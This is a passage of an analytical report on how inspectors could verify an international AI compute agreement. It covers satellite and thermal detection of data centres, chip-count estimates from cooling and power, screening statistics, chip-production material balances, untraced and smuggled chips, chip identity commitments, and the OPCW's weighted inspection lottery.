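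Thermal images could show the same thing more directly. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin miner's data centre in Rockdale, Texas. Its 3.5-metre resolution is sharp enough to show cooling systems and substations. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says that heat often reveals a site's start-up days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu is promoting its own product, though, and FAS lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

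### From cooling towers to chips

Analysts can estimate how many chips a data centre holds from photographs, partly by working out how much heat its cooling equipment can remove. On one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its cooling model, which is based on specifications for hundreds of products, used the number and size of the fans to estimate that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. That equals about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion, within 1% of the model's estimate.

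The next step is to estimate IT power, the power that the computers themselves use:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. For Google it should be between 1 and 1.2, which would give the building 175 to 210 megawatts. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's entry in the database, lists each of the three working buildings at only 79 megawatts, and its summary does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips. If so, the estimate from the towers is an upper limit, and the building's computers may use far less power.

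From IT power, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Here the overheads cover the rest of the server and the other computing equipment in the building. For Google's chips, the overhead factors multiply to 1.74. Outsiders can't see which chips are installed, so Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner had probably bought about three months earlier.

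Building 3, which probably opened around the end of June 2026, added 111,000 H100-equivalents to the estimate. If it holds only Google's TPU v7, which can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, it has around 48,000 chips. Building 1 has the same 79 megawatts but counts for only 40,000 H100-equivalents, and Building 2 counts for 48,000, apparently because Epoch AI assumes that they contain older chips. Guessing the wrong chip generation could change a building's estimate nearly threefold, even if the power figure were right.

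The power estimates are usually closer. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though it adjusted the model using some of the same data it used to check the errors. Analysts can make much larger errors by misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got a figure of 1.5 gigawatts. It noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, so it might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

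### What the public studies have tested

The FAS study examines how much an analyst can learn from ordinary satellite photographs. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, looked at two large data centres whose locations were already public: one under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee.

At Ajman, FAS compared images taken between May 2024 and November 2025 with announcements by the builder, Khazna. On 15 October 2024 Khazna said that work had begun, and an image from the day before supported this. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame still looked incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an inspector with these images would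 still have had good reason to doubt the original opening date of July to September 2025. Khazna later moved the opening to December 2026.

At Colossus, the analyst identified three substations, two kinds of cooling equipment and rows of gas turbines. The turbines had already caused a dispute. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 of them, although xAI had permission for only 15, according to FAS. By October, a satellite image showed 12. Comparing the number of turbines in an image with the number permitted is fairly close to how treaty inspectors would check a rule about outdoor equipment. AI chips are indoors, and FAS accepts that images support only broad estimates of their capacity.

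FAS also concludes that satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, even those of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, because the buildings can be too generic. Clouds can hide a site, and each recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Epoch AI's success in Madison County is consistent with this, because its researchers already knew which county to search and whose buildings to look for. Neither group has published a test in which analysts search a whole country without such hints.

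Epoch AI's database gives some idea of how much a well-organised public search can find. The 15% coverage that Koopmanschap and Barten cite dates from November 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the database's coverage at 44% of global AI computing capacity, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate had reached 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database now covers 99 data centres with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 160 megawatts each.

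The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites, on the United States and on data centres that opened in 2024 or later. It warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Public sources are also much poorer in some countries. Only three of the 86 sites in the earlier version were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes this to what open sources can verify. A list of inspection candidates drawn from the database would therefore overrepresent American sites and underrepresent Chinese ones.

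A computer could search far more images than a person, and in 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to detect data centres in them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The two smallest included a university cluster.

The four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four out of four about one time in sixteen. The test also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size at which the classifier starts to fail could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the sample. If there were 20, a classifier that missed one large site in eight on average would still have had a 7% chance of finding them all.

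Inspectors would also need to know how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centres. If it wrongly flagged 1% of buildings, a search of a million would produce about 10,000 false leads. FAS described automated detection as still mostly conceptual in 2026. Although a working classifier exists, that seems a fair judgement of how ready the technology is for inspectors.

### How recognition fades with size

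Koopmanschap and Barten examined the external signs of data centres of several sizes, assuming that nobody was trying to hide the sites. The table combines their findings with a count of large American data centres by the research firm Cleanview, reported in CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | Similar sites and buildings |
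|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 megawatts | A large site with rows of cooling equipment | About 100 data centres of at least 100 megawatts in the United States |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, factories and large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide, plus many ordinary buildings |
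| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide of this size or larger, plus millions of American businesses with similar power use |

The clue to a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. The computers would fit in about 2,000 square metres but give off around 10 megawatts of heat, so they need tall cooling towers on the ground or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

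That 3% still amounts to more than 150,000 small buildings with a cooling tower of some kind, because the country has nearly six million commercial buildings and almost all of them are in the smaller group. The argument therefore depends on analysts being able to tell a data centre's towers from the smaller rooftop units on other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts can, and expect satellites to be a useful first filter at this size.

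At 1,000 H100-equivalents, data centres no longer have cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for a one-megawatt data centre use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes also found at hospitals, hotels and offices. About 3% of American commercial buildings, or nearly 180,000, have some kind of central chiller. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole data centre fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of commercial buildings. Sharper pictures from an aircraft or drone would not help at this size, because there would be nothing distinctive to photograph.

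Electricity records become less useful in much the same way. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills and chip fabs also run continuously at 10 megawatts or more, and cold stores and telephone exchanges do so at around one megawatt. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records. Some new data centres have their own power plants because the grid cannot supply them quickly enough, so a utility's records could understate their demand.

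Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests largely on Clymer's test. They add that a more determined search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. The engineering argument about cooling supports a limit near 10,000, but not an exact number.

It would also be better to state the limit in megawatts, because analysts see the heat. By Epoch AI's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents would use about 21 megawatts at Huawei's Horinger site, which has less efficient chips, but only 7 megawatts in the newest building at Omaha. Epoch AI projects about 2 megawatts for a fifth building there, expected in July 2028. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would then be in the range where Clymer's classifier found nothing. An agreement that kept the same threshold in H100-equivalents would therefore become harder to verify each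 year, even if nobody tried to cheat.

AI data centres are harder to recognise when someone deliberately conceals them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide. They use the number of chips with no known owner to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster, but this gives only a rough upper limit. They describe the subject as under-investigated.

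### What is inside the building

Even a perfect image of a large data centre would not show whether it does AI work. Cryptocurrency mining is the hardest use to distinguish from AI, because miners also fill large buildings with specialised chips that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, averaging 75 megawatts each and reaching up to 500 at the largest. SatVu's image of a bitcoin mine at Rockdale shows hot cooling equipment and busy substations, much as one would expect at an AI site.

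Backup generators can help a little in distinguishing AI data centres from cryptocurrency mines. A miner loses some income when the power fails but can restart the machines afterwards, so mines often have few generators or none. However, operators of the largest AI data centres are also installing less backup. Some miners have also converted their sites to AI, so inspectors could not permanently rule out a mine.

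AI data centres are easier to distinguish from ordinary cloud data centres where the AI equipment needs much more cooling. At Horinger, work began on three zones in October 2023. Two of them later acquired enough cooling to suggest AI work, but the third did not. Epoch AI treats the zones as one data centre because it groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart. Inspectors who counted each zone separately might reasonably rank the third one lower.

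*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) applies the same idea with a statistical model. Its inputs include power capacity, the power used by each rack, the type of cooling and the size of the site. The researchers trained the model on data centres with public evidence of AI use and treated the rest as unknown, since a company may not have disclosed its AI use. They use the results to screen sites rather than to classify them firmly. Inspectors could borrow the method, but it would be weakest for the sites they most wanted to rank, because the owners of those sites publish little.

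The type and number of chips are also uncertain. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because these details are so hard to extract. Epoch AI's estimates show that analysts can do better when they also have purchase data, but they still have to allow for racks that may not be full. For Horinger's planned sixth building, Epoch AI starts from a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and reduces it to match the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76%, two figures that satellite images could not have provided.

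Finding out who owns a data centre may require a different kind of search. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public data to catalogue 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. But the operator may own the building and rent the computers to somebody else, often under a secret contract. At Omaha, Epoch AI is confident that Google owns the chips but labels as speculative its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses them. Inspectors might have to ask one company for access to the building, a second for the chips' serial numbers and a third for records of how the chips were used.

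## How can outside signs and production records narrow the list?

Outside signs can mislead, so any screening based on them will flag some buildings that do not matter (false positives) and clear some that do. Because so few of a country's buildings are AI sites, even a good test will usually flag more wrong buildings than right ones. Production records offer a separate check, since even a hidden data centre needs manufactured chips.

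### What screening keeps and loses

Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that might be AI data centres, and five of them matter to the agreement. A first test, perhaps of satellite images, catches 90% of the relevant sites and clears 95% of the others. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five relevant sites and about 50 of the other 995 buildings, which cuts the inspectors' list from 1,000 buildings to about 54.

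A second test, perhaps of electricity records, catches 80% of relevant sites and clears 90% of the others. If inspectors apply it to the 54 buildings, about nine remain, and three or four of them are relevant. But together the two tests have missed one or two of the original five relevant sites.

Inspectors could instead keep every building that either test flags. They would lose almost nothing, but the list would be much longer:

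| Buildings that inspectors keep | Length of list | Relevant sites on it | Relevant sites lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the first test flags | 54 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Those both tests flag | 9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Those either test flags | 149 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

The best rule depends on how many visits the inspectors can make. With ten visits, they could cover the whole nine-building list and find 3.6 relevant sites on average. Ten random visits would find only 0.8 from the list of 54 and 0.3 from the list of 149. Inspectors who could make 150 visits should prefer the longest list, because they would find nearly all five relevant sites.

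Another way to get the 9-building result is to multiply odds. Before any test, the odds that a building matters are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. The first test is 18 times as likely to flag a relevant site as an irrelevant one (90% against 5%), and the second is 8 times as likely (80% against 10%):

Odds after both tests = 1/199 × 18 × 8 = 0.72

Odds of 0.72 to 1 are a probability of about 42%, so inspectors would still visit the wrong building more than half the time. Real error rates for such tests are mostly unknown, so inspectors would have to estimate them from sites they had already visited.

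### Tests that fail on the same buildings

Multiplying the odds works only if the tests are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one does not make a false alarm on the other more likely. Satellite images and electricity records are not fully independent, because some sites, such as bitcoin mines, may look like AI data centres in both.

If 25 of the 50 false positives in the example were bitcoin mines, the second test would remove almost none of the mines. Inspectors would be left with about 30 buildings instead of nine, even though the test cleared 90% of irrelevant buildings overall. They would need a different kind of evidence to tell mines from AI sites, such as records of what the owner had bought.

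Tests can also miss the same sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect combining independent methods to make detection more likely, but a data centre too small to stand out in satellite images will probably not stand out in power records either. If both tests in the example missed the same sites, keeping every building that either flagged would catch 4.5 of the five, no better than the first test alone.

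*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification, including national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, and treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. A whistleblower can report a site whatever the size of its cooling towers, though a small site has fewer people who might talk. Delivery records should combine well with images because their main weakness, false paperwork, is different.

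### Following chips from one stage to the next

A material balance compares what went into a production stage with what came out or is still there:

Unexplained amount = opening stock + deliveries in − shipments out − scrap − closing stock

Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers in a month, each with 60 dies, and 70% of the dies work. That is 420,000 working dies, enough for 210,000 chips with two dies each. If inspectors know only that the yield (the share of dies that work) is between 65% and 75%, the total could be from 195,000 to 225,000 chips.

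Some chips then fail in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% survive in the more mature forms of CoWoS, which would leave about 185,000 to 223,000 finished chips. If the packaging plant reports only 170,000, the inspectors have to explain a shortfall of about 15,000 chips even at the lowest yields.

HBM records would help inspectors decide where to look. If each chip takes eight HBM stacks and the packaging plant received 1.4 million, it had enough memory for 175,000 chips, which fits its report, allowing for normal losses. The spare dies are then probably in storage or at another packager, so inspectors might start with the fab's shipping records. If the plant received 1.6 million stacks, it had enough memory for 200,000 chips, and inspectors should first count its stocks and finished products.

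| Mismatch | Possible innocent reason | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| More good dies than packaged chips | Dies in storage | The fab's die store and shipments to other packagers |
| More HBM than packaged chips need | Memory bought ahead | The packaging plant's stockroom and product counts |
| More packaged chips than dies | Dies from an earlier stock | The fab's wafer counts and nearby fabs |
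| More chips shipped than installed | Chips in transit or waiting for power | Server assemblers and distributors |

A report with no mismatch would be only modest reassurance. If the packaging plant reported 205,000 chips, the figure would fall well within the expected range, but the true number could still be nearly 18,000 higher. Nvidia's B200 is a two-die chip, and Epoch AI counts chips of its generation as about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. So about 44,000 H100-equivalents could go unreported in a month at one fairly small production line without causing a mismatch.

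Inspectors can also use the size of the gap to judge what kind of building to search for. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.08 kilowatts of IT power per B200, 18,000 missing chips would need about 37 megawatts. A single data centre of that size should be easy to see in satellite images, but if the chips were split among 40 sites, each site would need less than one megawatt and the images would probably not help.

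Better yield figures would shrink the gap. If inspectors knew that the yield was between 69% and 71%, the range before packaging would be 207,000 to 213,000 chips. They could get closer to that precision by having the fab keep its failed dies until someone counted them, though companies guard yield figures and might object. The count would be worth insisting on, because an operator who planned to divert chips would have good reason to understate the yield. Honest errors tend to cancel out over time, but understating the yield by five percentage points every month would hide 180,000 chips in a year.

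### What outside estimates can support

Outsiders have to run the same calculation with much worse data. Epoch AI starts from chip sales and works back to the parts:

Wafers used = chips made ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Epoch AI estimates that die yields for advanced processes are typically between 50% and 85%, and larger dies have lower yields. At 50% to 85%, the 10,000 wafers in the example could have produced between 150,000 and 255,000 chips before packaging.

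The number of wafers is uncertain too. TSMC publishes its revenue from each process but not the number of wafers, so Epoch AI divides the revenue by an assumed price, which for 3-nanometre wafers is $17,000 to $22,000. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, made its own estimates for 2025, which differ from Epoch AI's by about 93,000 wafers over the year, or 8%. AI chips take only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers, so an error of that size would be nearly as large as the number of AI chip wafers that inspectors would want to measure.

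Outsiders can make much better estimates from HBM and packaging, because the four big designers take most of the supply. Epoch AI's methodology leaves 13% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, or about 80,000 wafers, after subtracting the four designers' share, though its summary page gives them somewhat higher shares of logic and packaging. If each wafer held 15 large chips, the remainder would be enough for 1.2 million, but Epoch AI thinks some of it went to designers it does not track and the rest was unused. An inspector with the plant's production records could separate the two.

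Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. New capacity then lowered their share to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. A large undeclared customer would have had trouble getting capacity during the shortage. But Epoch AI treats the 99% figure cautiously, because in many runs of its model the four designers needed more than the estimated supply.

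Time lags can create a mismatch between HBM use and chip sales even when nothing is wrong. Plants package a chip about eight weeks before its sale (the range is 6 to 10 weeks for packaging and 8 to 16 for HBM), so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the HBM in a quarter's sales to the quarter before. Suppose sales rise from 100,000 chips in one quarter to 120,000 in the next. Plants would use about 113,000 chips' worth of HBM in the first quarter, and an inspector who ignored the lag would think memory for 13,000 chips had disappeared.

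Epoch AI could not assign about $2.65 billion of the $7.5 billion HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 to the four designers. Part of this remainder seems to have gone to Chinese companies, which were reportedly stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them around 7 million stacks that month, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The remainder fell to about $940 million in the following quarter.

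This would have been easy to miss from the shares alone. The four designers used 64% to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, so a remainder of 36% was barely unusual. But the remainder's dollar value had grown by about $1 billion in three months, because the whole market had grown by half. Epoch AI could also compare its figures with the stockpiling reports. The remainder supported those reports, but would have been weak evidence without them.

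### Chips with no known owner

Epoch AI has also estimated who owns the world's AI chips. Using its figures, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips can be traced to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI groups together, and 3.36 million belong to "other" owners. These counts are probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips would then be smaller.

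Epoch AI divided estimated chip sales among large buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). For Nvidia's biggest customers, it started from Nvidia's own statements that they provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI did not follow individual chips, so an inspector could use the result to estimate roughly how many chips Microsoft should declare, but not to find a missing rack.

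A chip can be untraced without being hidden. Many of the "other" owners are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and there are at least dozens of them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also lists government-backed projects outside the United States, research laboratories and companies that buy their own computers. Epoch AI can identify some owners in this group, such as Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents.

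Bookkeeping errors can also make chips appear untraced when nobody has hidden them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the group found it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "other". This had inflated the category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, equal to almost a third of the 3.36 million.

Some of the rest were smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. It assumes that these chips did not come from the largest buyers, so most of them presumably came from the "other" group. Smuggling them broke American export rules, but an inspector under an AI agreement might well find them in an ordinary, declared Chinese data centre.

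The count is now badly out of date, and no newer one appears to be public. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world total would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the same share were untraced, about 11 million of them would have no named owner.

Customs records can show where chips went even when their owner is unknown. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is not proof, because customs offices can record the same shipment differently, particularly when it passes through a third port. It would still be a good reason to look at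 Malaysian server assemblers and distributors before, say, Canadian ones.

Chips with a known owner can also go missing. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, puts the company's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. An ownership table would list all the ordered chips as Megaspeed's, so inspectors could spot the gap only by comparing orders with installed chips. Even then, some of the missing chips might be waiting for installation. By one Epoch AI estimate, which assumes a three-month delay between sale and use, only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

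Ownership also doesn't show who is using a chip. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity was in foreign data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Inspectors checking a Chinese developer's computing would have to add some of those sites to the candidate list.

### Giving every chip a name

A material balance can show that 18,000 chips are missing, but inspectors need identity numbers to tell which ones. Naci Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that factories commonly burn a number called an Electronic Chip ID into each die while it is still on the wafer. It usually encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Inspectors could read the number through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package.

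The chip's number is hard to forge because it is stored in tiny fuses, and a blown fuse cannot be restored. Someone with electrical access could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would take an ion-beam machine and an exposed die. A laboratory could probably find signs that someone had opened the package. At a data centre, a batch of chips with spoiled numbers would itself be suspicious.

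Cankaya infers that TSMC has kept a list of these numbers, since it needs them to track production. The title overstates the evidence, which is the industry standard rather than confirmation from TSMC. An insider could later delete entries to help smugglers. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing process secrets. Investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 photos of confidential material.

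Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of chip numbers now. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string that changes if the data changes. TSMC would hash each chip's number, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one string remained. That string, called the root of a Merkle tree, is the fingerprint. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without revealing the numbers or the size of the batch.

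Altering or deleting an entry later would change the root. TSMC could also prove that a particular chip was on the list without showing the rest of it. For a list of a million chips, it would need to give the inspector only that chip's entry and 20 other hashes. Web browsers already rely on the same method to check the certificates that identify websites.

The commitment would not show where a chip went, so Cankaya points to a scheme by Zhang and Guin (2019) in which every company that handles a chip signs a record of the handover. Inspectors could then cross off the chip numbers they had found in data centres and see who last signed for the others. If 18,000 chips were missing and one distributor had signed for 12,000 of them, its warehouse would be an obvious place to inspect. A company that signed for a chip would at least have to account for it, though smugglers would presumably lie in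 these records too. In December 2025 American authorities shut down a network that had used false shipping papers and shell companies to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China.

TSMC could also leave chips off the list before publishing the root. Cankaya considers this contrived, because someone would have had to plan for secret chips before governments cared about them. That seems right for chips made years ago, but less so for chips made once people expect an agreement. For those later chips, a material balance would be a useful check, because the number of entries on the list should be consistent with the number of wafers and a plausible yield. The list would also omit dies from other manufacturers, including those that SMIC makes for Huawei.

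### Parts bought before the inspectors arrived

Every material balance starts with an opening stock, and if inspectors don't know its size, the result can be wrong. A company that bought dies and memory years ago can keep assembling chips even if inspectors see no relevant wafers leaving any fab. Most stocks have a commercial purpose. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $3.8 billion of raw materials and $8.8 billion of unfinished products. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 finished H200 chips at the end of 2025, some of them probably held until they could be shipped to China with permission.

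Huawei's stocks are the best-known example. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls a store of finished dies a die bank. TSMC made the dies in Huawei's bank before export controls tightened, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*, which summarises the SemiAnalysis study. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected these dies to run out within nine months.

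China had also collected 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Even if each chip had only a third of an H100's capacity, together they would equal more than 500,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis expected this memory to last only until the end of 2025. No outsider seems to have counted what was left, though in September 2026 Epoch AI still considered HBM the main limit on Huawei's production.

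An inspector could use the memory supply to look for leftover stock. SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, The Decoder reports. If Huawei shipped many more than that, the extra memory must have come from old stock, smuggling or undeclared production. If the dies carry identity numbers, these could help narrow down the source, since a TSMC lot number would point to stockpiled dies and an unfamiliar number would point to a Chinese fab.

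New stocks of foreign-made dies should be harder to build up. Until November 2026, foundries and packagers could clear advanced chips for Chinese designers through self-certification, without an American licence. A new US rule closes that route, according to ChinaTalk. The rule does not affect parts already in China.

Inspectors would struggle to find such a stock by looking for a building. Epoch AI gives an HBM stack a standard footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres, so 13 million of them laid edge to edge would cover only about 1,600 square metres, and they would take up much less floor in trays on shelves. The room would need little power and no unusual cooling. An agreement would therefore need to require governments to declare their stocks of dies and HBM at the start, and inspectors could check those declarations against the sales records of TSMC, Samsung and the other suppliers.

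## How do chemical weapons inspectors choose among thousands of plants?

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) choose most of the commercial plants they visit by a weighted lottery. Every plant on the list has some chance of a visit, and plants that could more easily make weapons generally have a higher chance. The OPCW has run such lotteries since 2000. It has published its formula and several reports on the results, so outsiders can see how well the weighting works.

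### A long list and few visits

The OPCW checks that countries follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. The Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little use outside weapons, while industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals on a large scale. The Convention also covers thousands of plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because some of the plants could switch to making weapon ingredients. It calls these plants "other chemical production facilities". Governments declare them each year, and inspectors may visit those whose output is above a threshold.

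At the end of 2024, 4,441 of these plants in 80 countries were open to inspection, according to the OPCW (2025). Inspectors visited 137 of them that year, or 3%. At that rate they would need 32 years to visit each plant once. They visited 18% of Schedule 2 sites and 39% of Schedule 1 sites that same year. A visit to one of the 4,441 plants took about 8 inspector-days, far fewer than a full stocktaking at a large nuclear facility takes.

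Governments set the number of visits when they agree the budget. Before the pandemic the OPCW made 241 industrial inspections a year, counting all types of plant. This fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021 and recovered to 200 by 2024. In November 2025 the OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India had pressed for 241, and the Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) describes it as a return to normal rather than an increase. In March 2026 the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warned that poor security, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent inspectors from completing even the 210.

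From April 2000 to December 2007, inspectors visited 521 of the more than 4,560 other plants and detected no violations, according to Sengupta and Hassan's *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. This is only moderately reassuring, because if 20 of the plants had been breaking the rules, inspectors who chose plants at random and recognised every violation they saw would still have had about a 9% chance of missing all 20. In 2024 inspectors recorded no uncertainties at any of the 200 industrial sites they visited, but after 108 of the visits they recommended that governments add information to their declarations. Three of the plants had been listed by mistake.

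### How the OPCW scores a plant

The current method dates from 2011, and the OPCW has used it for inspections since January 2012. It starts with a relevance score called A15, which the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) defines as follows:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The number itself, raised to the power of 1.5 |
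| M | Yearly output | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for smaller or larger amounts |
| G | Type of product | 7, 3 or 1 |
| P | Whether any plant makes organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 7 if so, otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years since it, divided by 10 |

*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), a set of slides by two OPCW officials, confirms that the exponent applies only to N. Phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine matter because nerve agents and mustard gas contain one or more of them. The OPCW sets G at 7 for a group that includes pesticides and medicines, 3 for a group that includes plastics, and 1 for products such as soap and fertiliser. It adjusted these values in 2011 to fit what inspectors had seen on their visits.

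The output factor is the least obvious, since a mid-sized site gets three times the weight of a very large one. The OPCW doesn't explain this in its note, but it's probably because the biggest plants make one product continuously in equipment built for it, while medium-sized plants often switch between products.

One site can score over 1,000 times as much as another. A site with a single plant that makes 500 tonnes of soap ingredients a year scores 1. A pesticide site scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,176 if it has four plants, an output of 5,000 tonnes and some phosphorus chemistry, and nobody has inspected it in the past ten years.

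### From scores to a draw

The OPCW next ranks each country's unvisited plants by score and splits them into thirds. The top thirds from all countries form Pool A, the middle thirds Pool B and the bottom thirds Pool C. Pool D holds the plants that inspectors have already visited. Since 2014, a plant that makes both listed and unlisted chemicals has counted as visited even if inspectors came only for the listed ones.

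The OPCW assigns a fixed share of visits to each pool. For 2015 it had 4,278 plants to choose from and 169 visits to make. It reserved 20% of the visits, or 34, for repeat visits from Pool D. Of the other 135, 85% went to Pool A, 10% to Pool B and 5% to Pool C, or roughly 115, 13 and 7 visits. The OPCW describes this split as a balance between targeting and deterrence. The owner of a Pool C plant can expect no inspection in most years, but can't rule one out.

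The share of repeat visits was 5% from 2005 to 2011 and about 10% (16 of 162) in the plan for 2022. The Director-General reviews the share every year.

Finally, a computer draws plants from each pool. Every country gets two kinds of points:

Geographical points = 1 + ½ × √(number of the country's plants in the pool)

Technical points = 1 + ½ × √(sum of those plants' scores)

The OPCW calculates each country's share of all geographical points and of all technical points. The average of the two shares is the country's chance of being chosen in each draw. Within the country, every plant gets an equal part of the geographical share and a part of the technical share proportional to its score.

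Suppose that only two countries have plants in Pool A, and that the average score is 100 in both:

| | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the pool | 4 | 196 |
| Sum of scores | 400 | 19,600 |
| Geographical points | 2 (20%) | 8 (80%) |
| Technical points | 11 (13.4%) | 71 (86.6%) |
| Chance in one draw | 16.7% | 83.3% |

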